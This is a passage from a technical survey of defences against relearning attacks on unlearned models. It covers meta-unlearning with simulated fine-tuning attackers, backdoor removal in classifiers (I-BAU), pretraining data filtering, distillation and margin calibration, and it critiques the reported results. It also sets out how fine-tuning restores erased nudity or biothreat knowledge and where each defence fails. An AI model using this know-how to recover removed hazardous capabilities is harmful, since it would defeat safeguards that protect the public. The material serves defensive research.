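Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, applied a simulated attacker to Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that someone has added to an image, and its training loss $\ell$ is the error in that prediction. Let $D_a$ be the attacker's images, drawn from the forget set, and $D_r$ the retain set. The outer loss is

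$$L_{\text{out}} = -\ell(\phi_T; D_a) - \zeta\big[\ell(\phi_T; D_r) - \ell(\theta; D_r)\big].$$

The first term rewards the defender when the attacker still predicts the forgotten images badly. The bracketed term, weighted by $\zeta$, rewards damage to related harmless concepts during the attack, so that a model that relearns nudity, for example, forgets how to draw people. The defender adds this loss to an existing unlearning method.

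Gao and colleagues backpropagate through the attacker's gradient as well as through the attacked weights, so Meta-Unlearning uses the exact hypergradient. Their paper also contains what it calls a first-order approximation, but this is an expansion of the loss for a small attack step and does not replace the attack Jacobian. With $g_a$ and $g_r$ for the gradients on the two datasets at the released weights, and $\eta$ for the attacker's learning rate, one attack step gives

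$$L_{\text{out}} \approx -\ell(\theta; D_a) + \eta \lVert g_a \rVert^2 + \eta\zeta\, g_a^\top g_r.$$

Minimising the second term flattens the attacker's loss, as Booster does. Minimising the third turns the two gradients against each other, which SEAM later did with a cosine. The exact gradient of this expression is

$$-g_a + 2\eta H_a g_a + \eta\zeta\,(H_a g_r + H_r g_a),$$

where $H_a$ and $H_r$ are the Hessians of the two losses. A defender who used the first-order hypergradient would get

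$$-g_a + \eta H_a g_a + \eta\zeta\, H_r g_a,$$

which halves the flattening term and leaves out $H_a g_r$.

For small $\eta$, the leading term in both formulas is $-g_a$, so a descent step on the outer loss is mostly plain gradient ascent on the forgotten images. Some of Meta-Unlearning's benefit could therefore come from stronger ordinary unlearning. Training with no inner steps would have tested this, but the reported comparison covers only one, three and five steps.

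In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues added the outer loss to six unlearning methods that remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned each model and measured the share of generated images that a detector classified as nude. For the original model, this share was 97.2%. The table gives averages over the six methods.

| Model and fine-tuning images | 0 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps |
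|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning, nude images | 6.6% | 27.3% | 39.7% | 41.7% | 39.6% |
| Meta-Unlearning, nude images | 0.9% | 11.0% | 23.7% | 29.5% | 28.9% |
| Ordinary unlearning, harmless images | 6.6% | 12.3% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 14.8% |
| Meta-Unlearning, harmless images | 0.9% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Meta-Unlearning did better than ordinary unlearning throughout, but its lead shrank from 16 points after 50 steps to 11 after 300, and it was already ahead by nearly 6 points before the attack. The results with harmless images are good evidence that ordinary unlearning had left the concept in the weights, because pictures of dogs, houses and trees cannot teach a model to generate nudity. Meta-Unlearning left less of the concept to recover, and image quality before the attack was about the same for both methods.

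The damage to related concepts may not last. After one step of fine-tuning on nude images, a meta-unlearned model prompted for a woman produced a picture with no human features. Over the next eleven steps, it regained some ability to depict women, although the pictures remained poor. An attacker who continues fine-tuning for hundreds of steps may be able to repair most of the damage.

Gao and colleagues found that longer simulated attacks weakened the defence, in contrast to MLAC, TAR and PATCHER. The share of nude images after fine-tuning rose from 26.8% with one inner step to 28.2% with three and 32.4% with five. They do not explain why. The percentages are consistent with a test of 142 images, in which case the results for one and five steps would differ by only eight images. The comparison may also contain a mistake, because the image-quality scores for one inner step are identical to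 those given elsewhere for a model with no simulated attacker.

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report that Meta-Unlearning takes about two hours and more than 40 gigabytes of GPU memory, while their own defence takes about six minutes and 12 gigabytes. Their method records the model's internal activations for concepts that look like the erased one, finds the main directions of those activations, and removes those directions from each further unlearning update. It doesn't simulate an attacker.

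The twentyfold difference in time overstates how much slower exact gradients are. The projection method runs for 100 steps on a model that has already forgotten the concept. Gao and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, including the unlearning itself, when they combined Meta-Unlearning with ESD, a standard method for erasing concepts. If the two hours cover such a run, each Meta-Unlearning step takes about 7 seconds and each projection step about 4. The two timings also come from different hardware.

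The projection method stopped Van Gogh's style from returning under one attack, where a classifier's peak recognition rate fell from 71.4% to 28.6%. For golf balls, it delayed the return from checkpoint 1 of the attack to checkpoint 4, but gave no benefit when another unlearning method had done the erasing. Only the defender's updates go through the projection. An attacker can move the weights in any direction, so the method does not guarantee that the erasure will survive later fine-tuning, although Aladawi and colleagues claim it does. They describe the two defences as complementary and say the better choice depends on how the model encodes a concept.

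### Differentiating an end point

Implicit differentiation uses the equation that the attack's final weights satisfy, rather than the steps that led to them. Suppose an attacker's final weight $a$ satisfies $a^3 + a = z$ for some setting $z$. At $z = 2$, the solution is $a = 1$. Differentiating both sides gives $(3a^2 + 1)\,\frac{da}{dz} = 1$, so $\frac{da}{dz} = \frac{1}{4}$ at this point, regardless of which algorithm found the solution or how many steps it took.

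For an attacker who has reached a minimum of $L_{\text{att}}$, the equation is $\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\phi^*) = 0$, where $\phi^*$ stands for the final weights. If the loss also depends on a setting $z$, differentiating the equation gives

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{dz} = -H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{att}}}{\partial \phi\, \partial z},$$

with the Hessian $H$ and the mixed derivative both taken at $\phi^*$. The defender doesn't have to invert $H$ explicitly, since iterative solvers need only Hessian-vector products. But $H$ has to be invertible, which is a strong assumption for a neural network with many equally good settings of the weights. Engstrom and colleagues note that the method loses its guarantees for large non-convex problems.

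Implicit differentiation has a more basic problem with relearning, because the starting weights $\theta$ do not appear in the attacker's loss. The mixed derivative is therefore zero, so the formula gives a hypergradient of zero. This is correct for a bowl-shaped loss, but in a large network the formula leaves out the defender's influence over which minimum the attacker reaches.

Some meta-learning methods get around the problem by adding a penalty for moving away from the start. If the attacker minimises

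$$L_{\text{att}}(\phi) + \tfrac{\kappa}{2} \lVert \phi - \theta \rVert^2,$$

the condition at the minimum is $\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\phi^*) + \kappa(\phi^* - \theta) = 0$. Differentiating this with respect to $\theta$ gives the attack Jacobian,

$$J = \big(I + H/\kappa\big)^{-1}.$$

In the earlier example with curvatures 9 and 0.1, setting $\kappa = 1$ keeps 10% of a shift in the steep direction and 91% in the flat one. Ten attack steps at a learning rate of 0.1 kept almost none of the shift in the steep direction and 90% in the flat one. For an outer gradient of $(1, 1)$, the two resulting hypergradients have a cosine similarity of 0.99, while the first-order approximation has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the ten-step hypergradient. A reasonable choice of $\kappa$ is $1/(\eta T)$, which is 1 here, because shifts remain after the attack mainly where the curvature is well below that value.

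The defender therefore gets a useful approximation from a single Hessian, without storing the path. But real attackers don't use the penalty, and they usually stop before converging. On a non-convex loss, $H + \kappa I$ may have negative or zero eigenvalues, and then the formula can be badly wrong.

### Backdoors and a simulated auditor

Implicit differentiation works more naturally when the attacker's problem contains the model, as in backdoor removal. A backdoored classifier works normally until someone adds a trigger pattern to the input. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2021) introduces I-BAU, which treats removal as two opposing problems. The inner problem is to find a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model fail on clean data, and the outer problem is to change the weights so that the perturbation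 stops working.

With $L$ for the loss that the perturbation raises and the defender lowers, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta, \delta) + \left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta L(\theta, \delta).$$

The first part treats the perturbation as fixed. The second part, which I-BAU obtains by implicit differentiation, accounts for how the best perturbation changes with the weights. Leaving it out tends to make this kind of backdoor removal unstable. By Danskin's theorem, however, the second part would be zero if $\delta$ were the unique maximiser, so it can matter only when the inner search is incomplete. The implicit formula is also less reliable in that case, because it assumes the search has converged.

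Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU was the only defence that worked consistently against all eleven backdoor attacks they tried, and that it needed as few as 100 clean examples. In the standard setting with one trigger and one target class, it took 7.35 seconds on average. According to the method's code repository, *I-BAU*, this is more than 13 times faster than the most efficient alternative. I-BAU's inner problem is much smaller than a fine-tuning attack because it searches over an input perturbation instead of billions of weights. These results therefore don't show that implicit differentiation would work against relearning.

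Di, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, simulate an attacker who tries to determine whether particular images were in the training data. The attacker collects the model's outputs on the forget set and on unseen test images, then trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The unlearner updates the model to make this classifier fail while keeping the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set low.

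Here the auditor's classifier depends directly on the unlearned model, because the model's outputs are its training data. Training a linear support vector machine, the type used in the experiments, is also a convex problem, so the conditions for an optimal classifier form a set of equations that the unlearner can differentiate. Let $w$ be the classifier's weights, $s_{\text{tr}}$ the outputs used to train it, $s_{\text{val}}$ the outputs used to test it, and $M$ its success. Then

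$$\frac{dM}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial s_{\text{val}}} \frac{\partial s_{\text{val}}}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial M}{\partial w} \frac{dw}{ds_{\text{tr}}} \frac{\partial s_{\text{tr}}}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first part of the gradient treats the classifier as fixed, and the second accounts for the auditor retraining it. The paper's formula shows only the second part, though standard automatic differentiation would include both. The time needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of the problem's size, which is manageable for a linear classifier but would be infeasible for the weights of a language model.

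Di and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 classifiers by unlearning a random tenth of the training images. The table shows accuracy in percent. An auditor who guesses at random scores 50%.

| Method | CIFAR-10, test images | CIFAR-10, forget set | CIFAR-10, auditor | CIFAR-100, test images | CIFAR-100, forget set | CIFAR-100, auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 92.9 | 92.3 | 50.7 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 51.8 |
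| Gradient ascent | 93.0 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 71.6 | 100.0 | 69.8 |
| SCRUB | 92.5 | 99.6 | 55.3 | 71.0 | 99.9 | 70.2 |
| Simulated auditor | 89.4 | 93.5 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 54.1 |

On the forget set, the simulated auditor brought the model much closer to a retrained model than gradient ascent or SCRUB did. On CIFAR-10, it took 1.5 minutes, compared with 15 for retraining. The paper calls the loss of test accuracy minimal, but on CIFAR-100 it was almost 7 points. One result on newsgroup posts looks like an error, because the unlearned model scored 100% on the test set and the retrained one scored 85%.

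Di and colleagues also compared the method with and without the auditor, and the model's losses on forget-set and test images were more alike with it, especially on CIFAR-100. As with MLAC, this comparison tests the value of simulating an attacker. Testing the gradient would require keeping the auditor and removing only the second part of the formula. The evaluation focuses on privacy rather than relearning, and Siddiqui and colleagues had found that models can pass a simple membership test and still recover forgotten images when fine-tuned.

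### Exact and first-order gradients on the same model

The papers on MLAC, TAR, MUDMAN, PATCHER, SEAM, Booster and Meta-Unlearning don't report training one model with the exact hypergradient and another with the first-order approximation, then trying to make both relearn. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a comparison. The closest evidence is the comparison of full and first-order MAML and SEAM's test of different finite-difference distances.

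The experiment is feasible for a model with a billion weights. At four bytes per number, one AdamW state takes 12 gigabytes. For a 64-step attack, REPLAY with $k = 8$ would store 16 states, or 192 gigabytes, which is less than a third of the GPU memory that Tamirisa and colleagues had for TAR. A smaller model would allow more repetitions, which matter because a defence can turn out differently each time it is trained.

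Both defenders should fork a fresh attacker for every update and use the same batches, outer loss and number of attack steps. Each should be trained at several weights on the outer loss, and relearning should be compared between models of equal general ability. Using the same weight for both would be less fair because, in the example with curvatures 9 and 0.1, the first-order gradient is 56% longer than the exact one, which would make the first-order defender favour resistance over usefulness. A third group, trained with no inner steps, would show how much simulating the attack contributes by itself.

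Exact gradients also take more computation. Giving both methods the same number of updates would isolate the effect of gradient accuracy. Matching their computing budgets instead would test the choice a developer would face, because the first-order defender could use the saved computation to simulate longer attacks or more kinds of attacker. During training, the researchers should record the cosine between the two gradients and periodically test metasmoothness. If the cosine stayed close to 1, equal results would be weak evidence about whether gradient accuracy matters. If the exact hypergradient did worse, the metasmoothness scores would help show whether erratic training was the cause.

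The relearning tests should start with the simulated attack and then change one thing at a time, such as the number of steps, the data, the optimiser or the use of adapters. They should also use independent facts and a never-trained model for comparison. If the exact hypergradient helped only against the simulated attack, a developer would gain more from simulating a wider range of attackers. If it also helped against longer and different attacks, the extra computation could be justified. If it made no difference even against the simulated attack, despite low cosine similarity and smooth training, the dropped Jacobian would probably not explain why first-order methods fail in that setting.

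## Resistance to relearning without a simulated attacker

A developer can also try to prevent relearning without simulating an attack. Some methods keep hazardous text out of pretraining, some copy a model's behaviour into partly new weights, and others change how ordinary unlearning updates the weights. None of them needs a hypergradient, so their results show how much resistance is possible without one. Filtering the pretraining data is the most durable of these methods and has withstood much longer attacks than TAR has. But these methods differ from TAR in more than the gradient, and few researchers have tested both kinds of defence in the same way.

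### Filtering the pretraining data

If a model never trained on a subject, an attacker who fine-tunes it has to teach the material from the beginning rather than recover suppressed knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without. Their filter uses a list of terms that a language model extracted from WMDP's biology papers. The stricter version drops every document that contains at least two of these terms, which removes 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The milder version does the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checks the flagged documents and keeps the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

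The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the comparison models with post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They stopped training the unfiltered model when it reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so it is unclear whether filtering would work as well for a stronger model. A stronger model knows more related science, so it could learn the missing material faster.

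Those safeguards did not include TAR, which O'Brien and colleagues left out because it is delicate and takes a lot of computation, and because other researchers had found it weak against fine-tuning. Their closest substitute was circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which the simulated attacker disturbs the model's internal activations instead of fine-tuning its weights. The figures of 10,000 steps for filtering and several hundred for TAR therefore come from different models and different attacks, but these differences probably don't explain all of such a large gap.

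Filtering requires a developer to choose the subject before pretraining, and a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such prompts.

### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add active suppression to filtering in *DETER*. They trained models of up to 1.03 billion weights on educational web pages, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A classifier ranks the pages by medical content, and the filter removes the highest-ranked pages until it has cut 20% of the tokens. Every 50 training steps, the developer takes one gradient ascent step on the most medical quarter of the removed text.

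Each model's resistance was measured by fine-tuning it on medical papers from PubMed until its loss on other PubMed text matched that of an unfiltered model. The table shows how many million tokens this took. Token filtering removes individual medical words and phrases instead of whole pages.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
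|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression multiplied the resources an attacker needed by about 20, while RMU, applied after pretraining, multiplied them by 1.5. The model's loss on general text was almost the same as without filtering. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the tokens used in pretraining, and each result comes from a single pretraining run. Glarou and Jaggi leave a comparison with TAR to future work.

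The filtered models here relearned after about 0.1 million tokens, whereas those of O'Brien and colleagues resisted relearning for 300 million. The two targets are very different, because a model can lower its loss on medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but answering WMDP questions requires particular facts. The attack continued well after the PubMed loss had recovered, and at the end the largest suppressed model was still worse than the filtered one on medical questions. By then, token filtering had caught up with suppression.

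In a side experiment, the forget loss before an attack was again a poor guide to how much fine-tuning the attacker would need. Suppression and pretraining normally keep separate running averages in the optimiser. When they shared these averages in a model with 224 million weights, suppression raised the PubMed loss by 25.2 instead of 8.1, but the attacker needed only 2.5 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone, compared with 3.4 times when the averages were separate. Sharing also did far more damage to the model's performance on biology, the retained subject closest to the one being suppressed.

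Plain gradient ascent gave the best trade-off among seven suppression losses. The seven included maximum entropy, which had worked better than negated cross-entropy in TAR, so a loss that works well at a simulated attacker's weights may not be the best choice without one. Gradient ascent usually damages the model, but the ordinary pretraining between suppression steps may repair that damage.

### Copying behaviour into new weights

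Two models can behave identically and still differ greatly in how fast they relearn. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's outputs in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students matched the oracle almost perfectly.

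When the researchers fine-tuned all three on Korean, the student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the other student learned it about as slowly as the oracle. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the forgotten skills, gave the same result.

In the notation of the two-level problem, these students have nearly the same $L_{\text{out}}(\theta)$ but different $L_{\text{out}}(\phi_T(\theta))$. A defender who looks only at the released weights cannot tell them apart, even with a perfect copy of the ideal model for comparison. The defender can detect the difference by simulating an attack, or avoid it by starting from weights that never held the knowledge.

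Lee and colleagues used the second approach by unlearning a model in the ordinary way and then training a randomly initialised student to copy it. This process is called distillation. The student picked up the wanted behaviour without the hidden knowledge, and in some cases relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so their method UNDO only damages the unlearned model before distilling it:

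$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\theta_u$ stands for the unlearned weights and $N$ for noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the student keeps 40% of every weight and receives noise at 6% of the usual scale. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the remaining knowledge, but the student takes longer to recover its other abilities.

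At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. UNDO also improved resistance on WMDP. However, it depends on a good teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher unlearned with RMU kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the one unlearned by maximising entropy, and distillation helped it less.

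### Distance from the original weights

Noise and distillation both move a model far from its original weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that their image classifiers tended to resist relearning better when unlearning had moved the weights further. SCRUB and Circuit Breakers, which failed the retain-set test, had barely moved them.

Three methods build on this observation. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while directly maximising the distance from the original weights. Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and the new model, so that a barrier of high loss separates them. The first two resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. CBFT produced a larger barrier but less distance, and resisted relearning less than the first two,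 which suggests that distance matters more than the barrier.

The same study includes a rare direct comparison with TAR. After unlearning with SCRUB or Circuit Breakers, a second stage of Weight Dist Reg or CBFT made the classifier substantially more resistant, whereas a second stage of TAR added no resistance. This is evidence that simulating an attacker doesn't guarantee resistance, but it doesn't show which part of TAR failed, and TAR was designed for language models.

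Distance in weight space can't be the real cause of resistance. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, moves the weights a long way but leaves every output the same. Fine-tuning the reordered network also follows the same course as before, with the neurons in different places. Distance probably predicts resistance in these experiments because it reflects how extensively training has changed the network's computation. The most resistant classifiers also had the lowest accuracy on test images.

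### Minor components

Resistance to relearning may depend more on the direction of a change in activations than on its size. Xiao and colleagues split the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the few components with the most variance. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of these changes, but a much smaller share of the changes in components with less variance.

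Their explanation uses a linear approximation of the network. If the activations have variance $\sigma_k^2$ along component $k$, the share of the change that an attack of $T$ steps reverses is about

$$R_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T),$$

for some constant $c$. Suppose $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, the attack has reversed 99% of the change in the first and 5% in the second. After 1,000 steps, it has reversed 63% of the second as well.

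This formula is closely related to the attack Jacobian, which leaves a share $(1 - \eta a)^T$ of a shift along a direction of constant curvature $a$, or approximately $\exp(-\eta a T)$ if $\eta a$ is small. If curvature rises in proportion to variance, the exact hypergradient scales each direction by the surviving share $1 - R_k$, while the first-order hypergradient applies no such scaling. Xiao and colleagues' minor component unlearning crudely applies the exact scaling without simulating an attack. It removes the average activation and the leading components before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the remaining components.

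The table shows the method's effect when combined with CIR, which removes common directions from the update itself. The attack followed Deeb and Roger's design.

| Test questions | Method | General accuracy | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | CIR with minor components | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
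| WMDP biology | CIR with minor components | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Dates of events | CIR | 64.6% | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| Dates of events | CIR with minor components | 63.8% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise how much the gap between the last two columns narrows. On cybersecurity it falls from 17.0 points to 5.7, but half of that drop comes from a higher score before the attack. With CIR alone, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so a return to guessing would have raised its accuracy by 5 points. The scores after relearning are a fairer measure, and on these the new method still does better by 3 to 9 points.

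Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions gave 37.6% on cybersecurity, no better than CIR alone, so the benefit seems to come from avoiding the dominant components. This is indirect evidence for exact hypergradients, which also put little weight on directions that an attack quickly resets. But the benefit was small without CIR. On cybersecurity, adding minor components to RMU lowered accuracy after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%, and general accuracy fell by more than 3 points.

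### Margin calibration

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the forget loss. The paper compares the margins of unlearned models with those of a reference model trained only on the retain set, where the margin is the log-probability of the correct next token minus that of its strongest competitor. Across fourteen unlearning methods and three sizes of Llama 3, the margin on forgotten answers stayed above the reference's in 41 of 42 cases, and in the other case training had ruined the model.

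For losses such as NPO, the explanation is that the gradient fades as the correct token becomes unlikely. The retain loss keeps pushing, and training settles before the margin gets down to the reference's level. Margin calibration adds a term whose gradient doesn't fade in this way. For a token with margin $m$ and reference margin $m_{\text{ref}}$, the term is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\kappa(m - m_{\text{ref}})}\big).$$

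With the published setting $\kappa = 5$, the first term's slope is 0.993 when the margin is 1 above the reference and 0.007 when it is 1 below. Training therefore keeps lowering the margin at nearly full strength until it is close to the reference. A second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the reference's.

The main test used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. An attacker fine-tuned each model on 20 forgotten examples, and the researchers scored its answers to the remaining forgotten examples by their overlap with the true text. Margin calibration improved all fourteen methods and lowered the average score after the attack from 0.41 to 0.18. It also lowered TOFU's measure of usefulness from 0.27 to 0.11. The standard version requires the retrained reference, which a developer of a large model won't have. A version without it was nearly as resistant, but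 usefulness fell further, to 0.07.

A score of 0.18 may be too low to represent clean removal. A Llama-2-7B model that never trained on the authors in TOFU's forget set scores 0.41 in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026), because even a wrong answer shares some words with the right one. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that margin calibration suppresses answers well beyond what retraining would do. The margins also suggest this. On the smallest Llama model, they ended on average 30.8 below those of the retrained model, which makes the correct token about 24 trillion times less likely, relative to its strongest competitor, than in the retrained model.

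Yin and colleagues also prove a bound for an attacker with a limited budget. Let $\Delta_0$ be the released model's average margin minus the reference's, and $\Delta_N$ the same difference after $N$ attack steps. If no step moves the weights by more than $s$, then

$$\Delta_N \le \Delta_0 + N s G + \tfrac{1}{2} N s^2 L + \varepsilon.$$

Here $G$ is the largest gradient of a smoothed version of the margin at any point the attacker can reach, $L$ bounds how fast this gradient changes, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for the smoothing. If $\Delta_0$ is −30 and each step can raise the margin by at most 0.1, the margin stays below the reference's for nearly 300 steps, whatever data or optimiser the attacker uses. Few other relearning results cover a whole class of attackers.

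The bound is loose in practice. In the attacks that Yin and colleagues measured, it exceeded the real change by a factor of 10 to 100, so they rely mainly on experiments. The bound also does not depend on how the defender found the weights, so training with a simulated attacker could give the same guarantee if it lowered $\Delta_0$ or $G$. But training that makes the region around the released weights very steep, as TAR seems to, could increase $G$ and weaken the guarantee even while it delays ordinary attacks.

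### Less informative optimisers

Lang and colleagues left the unlearning loss alone and changed the optimiser. At the least informative end are zeroth-order methods, which shift all the weights by a small amount $\mu$ along random directions $u_i$ and compare the resulting losses:

$$\widehat{\nabla} f(\theta) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(\theta + \mu u_i) - f(\theta - \mu u_i)}{2\mu}\, u_i.$$

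On average, this estimate follows the slope of a blurred loss, whose value at each point is the average of the original loss around that point. To do well on the blurred loss, a model must tolerate small random changes to its weights. The estimates are very noisy, so Lang and colleagues also tried a hybrid that alternates between 20 steps of Adam and 20 zeroth-order steps.

The table shows results for unlearning Harry Potter books with NPO. The scores measure knowledge of the forgotten and retained material before and after 100 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forget set.

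| Optimiser | Forgotten, before | Forgotten, after | Retained, before | Retained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 59.4 | 36.8 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Adam | 0 | 34.8 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Adam with gradient signs only | 0 | 25.8 | 35.9 | 52.5 |
| Zeroth-order | 23.9 | 16.4 | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 54.8 | 38.5 |

The attack also harmed the original model (first row), so Adam's 34.8 after the attack is almost complete recovery. The zeroth-order model scored lower on knowledge of the books after the attack than before it, but it had also lost much of its retained knowledge, so some of its apparent resistance is general damage. The hybrid gives the strongest result, with no measurable recovery and better retained knowledge, though its retained-knowledge score also fell 16 points during the attack.

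Lang and colleagues attribute the difference to the optimiser's tolerance of noise. Learning rates could explain part of it, since they searched rates up to 0.00005 for the zeroth-order and hybrid methods but only up to 0.00001 for the others. Higher rates tend to move the weights further, and Siddiqui and colleagues link larger weight changes to resistance. Lang and colleagues also found that models unlearned with Adam and with the zeroth-order method lie in separate regions, and that performance does not stay steady along the straight path between them.

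They describe the hybrid as a game between a leader and a follower, which is another name for a two-level problem, but both players work on unlearning and neither simulates an attacker. BLADE (2026) is also a two-level method without an attacker, and fine-tuning the model undoes some of its unlearning. Having two levels is therefore not enough for a method to anticipate relearning; the inner level has to include the fine-tuning.

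### Gauss-Newton unlearning

At the other extreme, McKinney and colleagues use detailed curvature information. Their method, K-FADE, looks for the change to the weights that suppresses the forget set most for a given change in the model's outputs on the retain set. To a good approximation for small steps, the answer is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\, G_r^{-1} \nabla L_f(\theta),$$

where $\beta$ is a step size, $L_f$ is a loss that rises as forgetting improves, and $G_r$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which describes how strongly each direction affects the retain-set outputs. The update moves far in directions that barely affect those outputs. Storing $G_r$ in full is impossible for a large model, so K-FADE approximates it layer by layer as a product of two much smaller matrices. This captures interactions between weights that a diagonal approximation, such as SOUL's, ignores.

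K-FADE has little effect on abilities it does not target. On Zephyr-7B, eight steps lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, while general accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. The model's outputs on ordinary instructions changed about half as much as with RMU. But after 200 steps of fine-tuning on related documents, the model regained nearly all of its lost biology accuracy. McKinney and colleagues say that the method does not protect open-weight models. A company that controls the weights can restore much of the unlearning by adding the original update again after a customer fine-tunes the model.

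The comparison within the study doesn't support the idea that precise gradients make relearning easier, although this result may suggest it when read alongside Lang and colleagues' results. RMU and ELM, which don't use second-order updates, also failed after fine-tuning, and K-FADE held up best when the fine-tuning text was unrelated Wikipedia articles.

Neither method differentiates through an attack, so neither study tests the accuracy of a hypergradient. K-FADE computes its curvature from the retain-set outputs, not the attacker's loss. Suppose the retain-set curvature is 100 along one weight and 1 along another, and the forget gradient is $(1, 1)$. The Gauss-Newton update is then proportional to $(0.01, 1)$, which is exactly right for its own objective whatever the attacker's loss. If the attacker's loss has curvature 9 along the second weight, ten attack steps at a learning rate of 0.1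 erase almost all of the change to that weight. If that curvature is 0.1, about 90% of the change survives.

The zeroth-order result doesn't settle the question either. Zeroth-order gradient estimates are noisy, but they average to the gradient of a smoothed loss, whereas the first-order hypergradient has a systematic error that remains however many batches the defender averages. A zeroth-order optimiser could produce a noisy estimate of the exact hypergradient for a slightly smoothed outer loss by running the whole simulated attack from pairs of shifted starting points.

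### Limits on any defence

Removing knowledge from a model doesn't guarantee tamper resistance, since the attacker's data can teach it again. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal doesn't set a minimum number of examples or steps for relearning. The filtered model with 1.03 billion weights had been trained on little medical text, yet training on 100,000 tokens was enough to lower its PubMed loss to the unfiltered model's level.

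Removing knowledge isn't necessary to resist an attacker with a small budget, because a model can withstand a short relearning attack and still contain the knowledge. The outer loss doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from well-hidden knowledge, and computing its exact gradient wouldn't change this.

The compute needed to train a new model sets an upper limit on resistance to relearning. Adding suppression to filtering increased the compute needed for relearning twentyfold, so filtering alone does not reach that limit. Resistance could in principle still increase a lot, because the most resistant model in that study relearned after training on a ten-thousandth as many tokens as were used in its pretraining. But the knowledge that makes a model useful also helps it learn related subjects, so a developer who wants to keep biology and block a small part of it may have to accept resistance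 far below the limit.

Rosati and colleagues have studied defences that slow the attacker's convergence instead of removing knowledge. This approach is fragile, but a small example shows how it can work. Suppose a model's output contains the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and a squared-error loss is at its minimum. The curvature along the steepest direction is $a^2 + b^2 = 2$. Changing the weights to 100 and 0.01 leaves the output the same but raises that curvature to about 10,000, so gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below 0.0002. Before the change, the attacker could correct a third weight with curvature 2 in a single step at a learning rate of 0.5. At 0.0001, halving that weight's error takes about 3,500 steps.

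The defender hasn't removed anything in this example. The slowdown depends on how the weights represent the model's function, and an attacker who represents the same function with balanced weights relearns at the original speed. An optimiser that scales each weight's step separately may also avoid much of the delay. If the defender simulated an attacker using plain gradient descent on the released weights, the measured resistance would be very high, and the exact hypergradient would correctly show how to increase it further.
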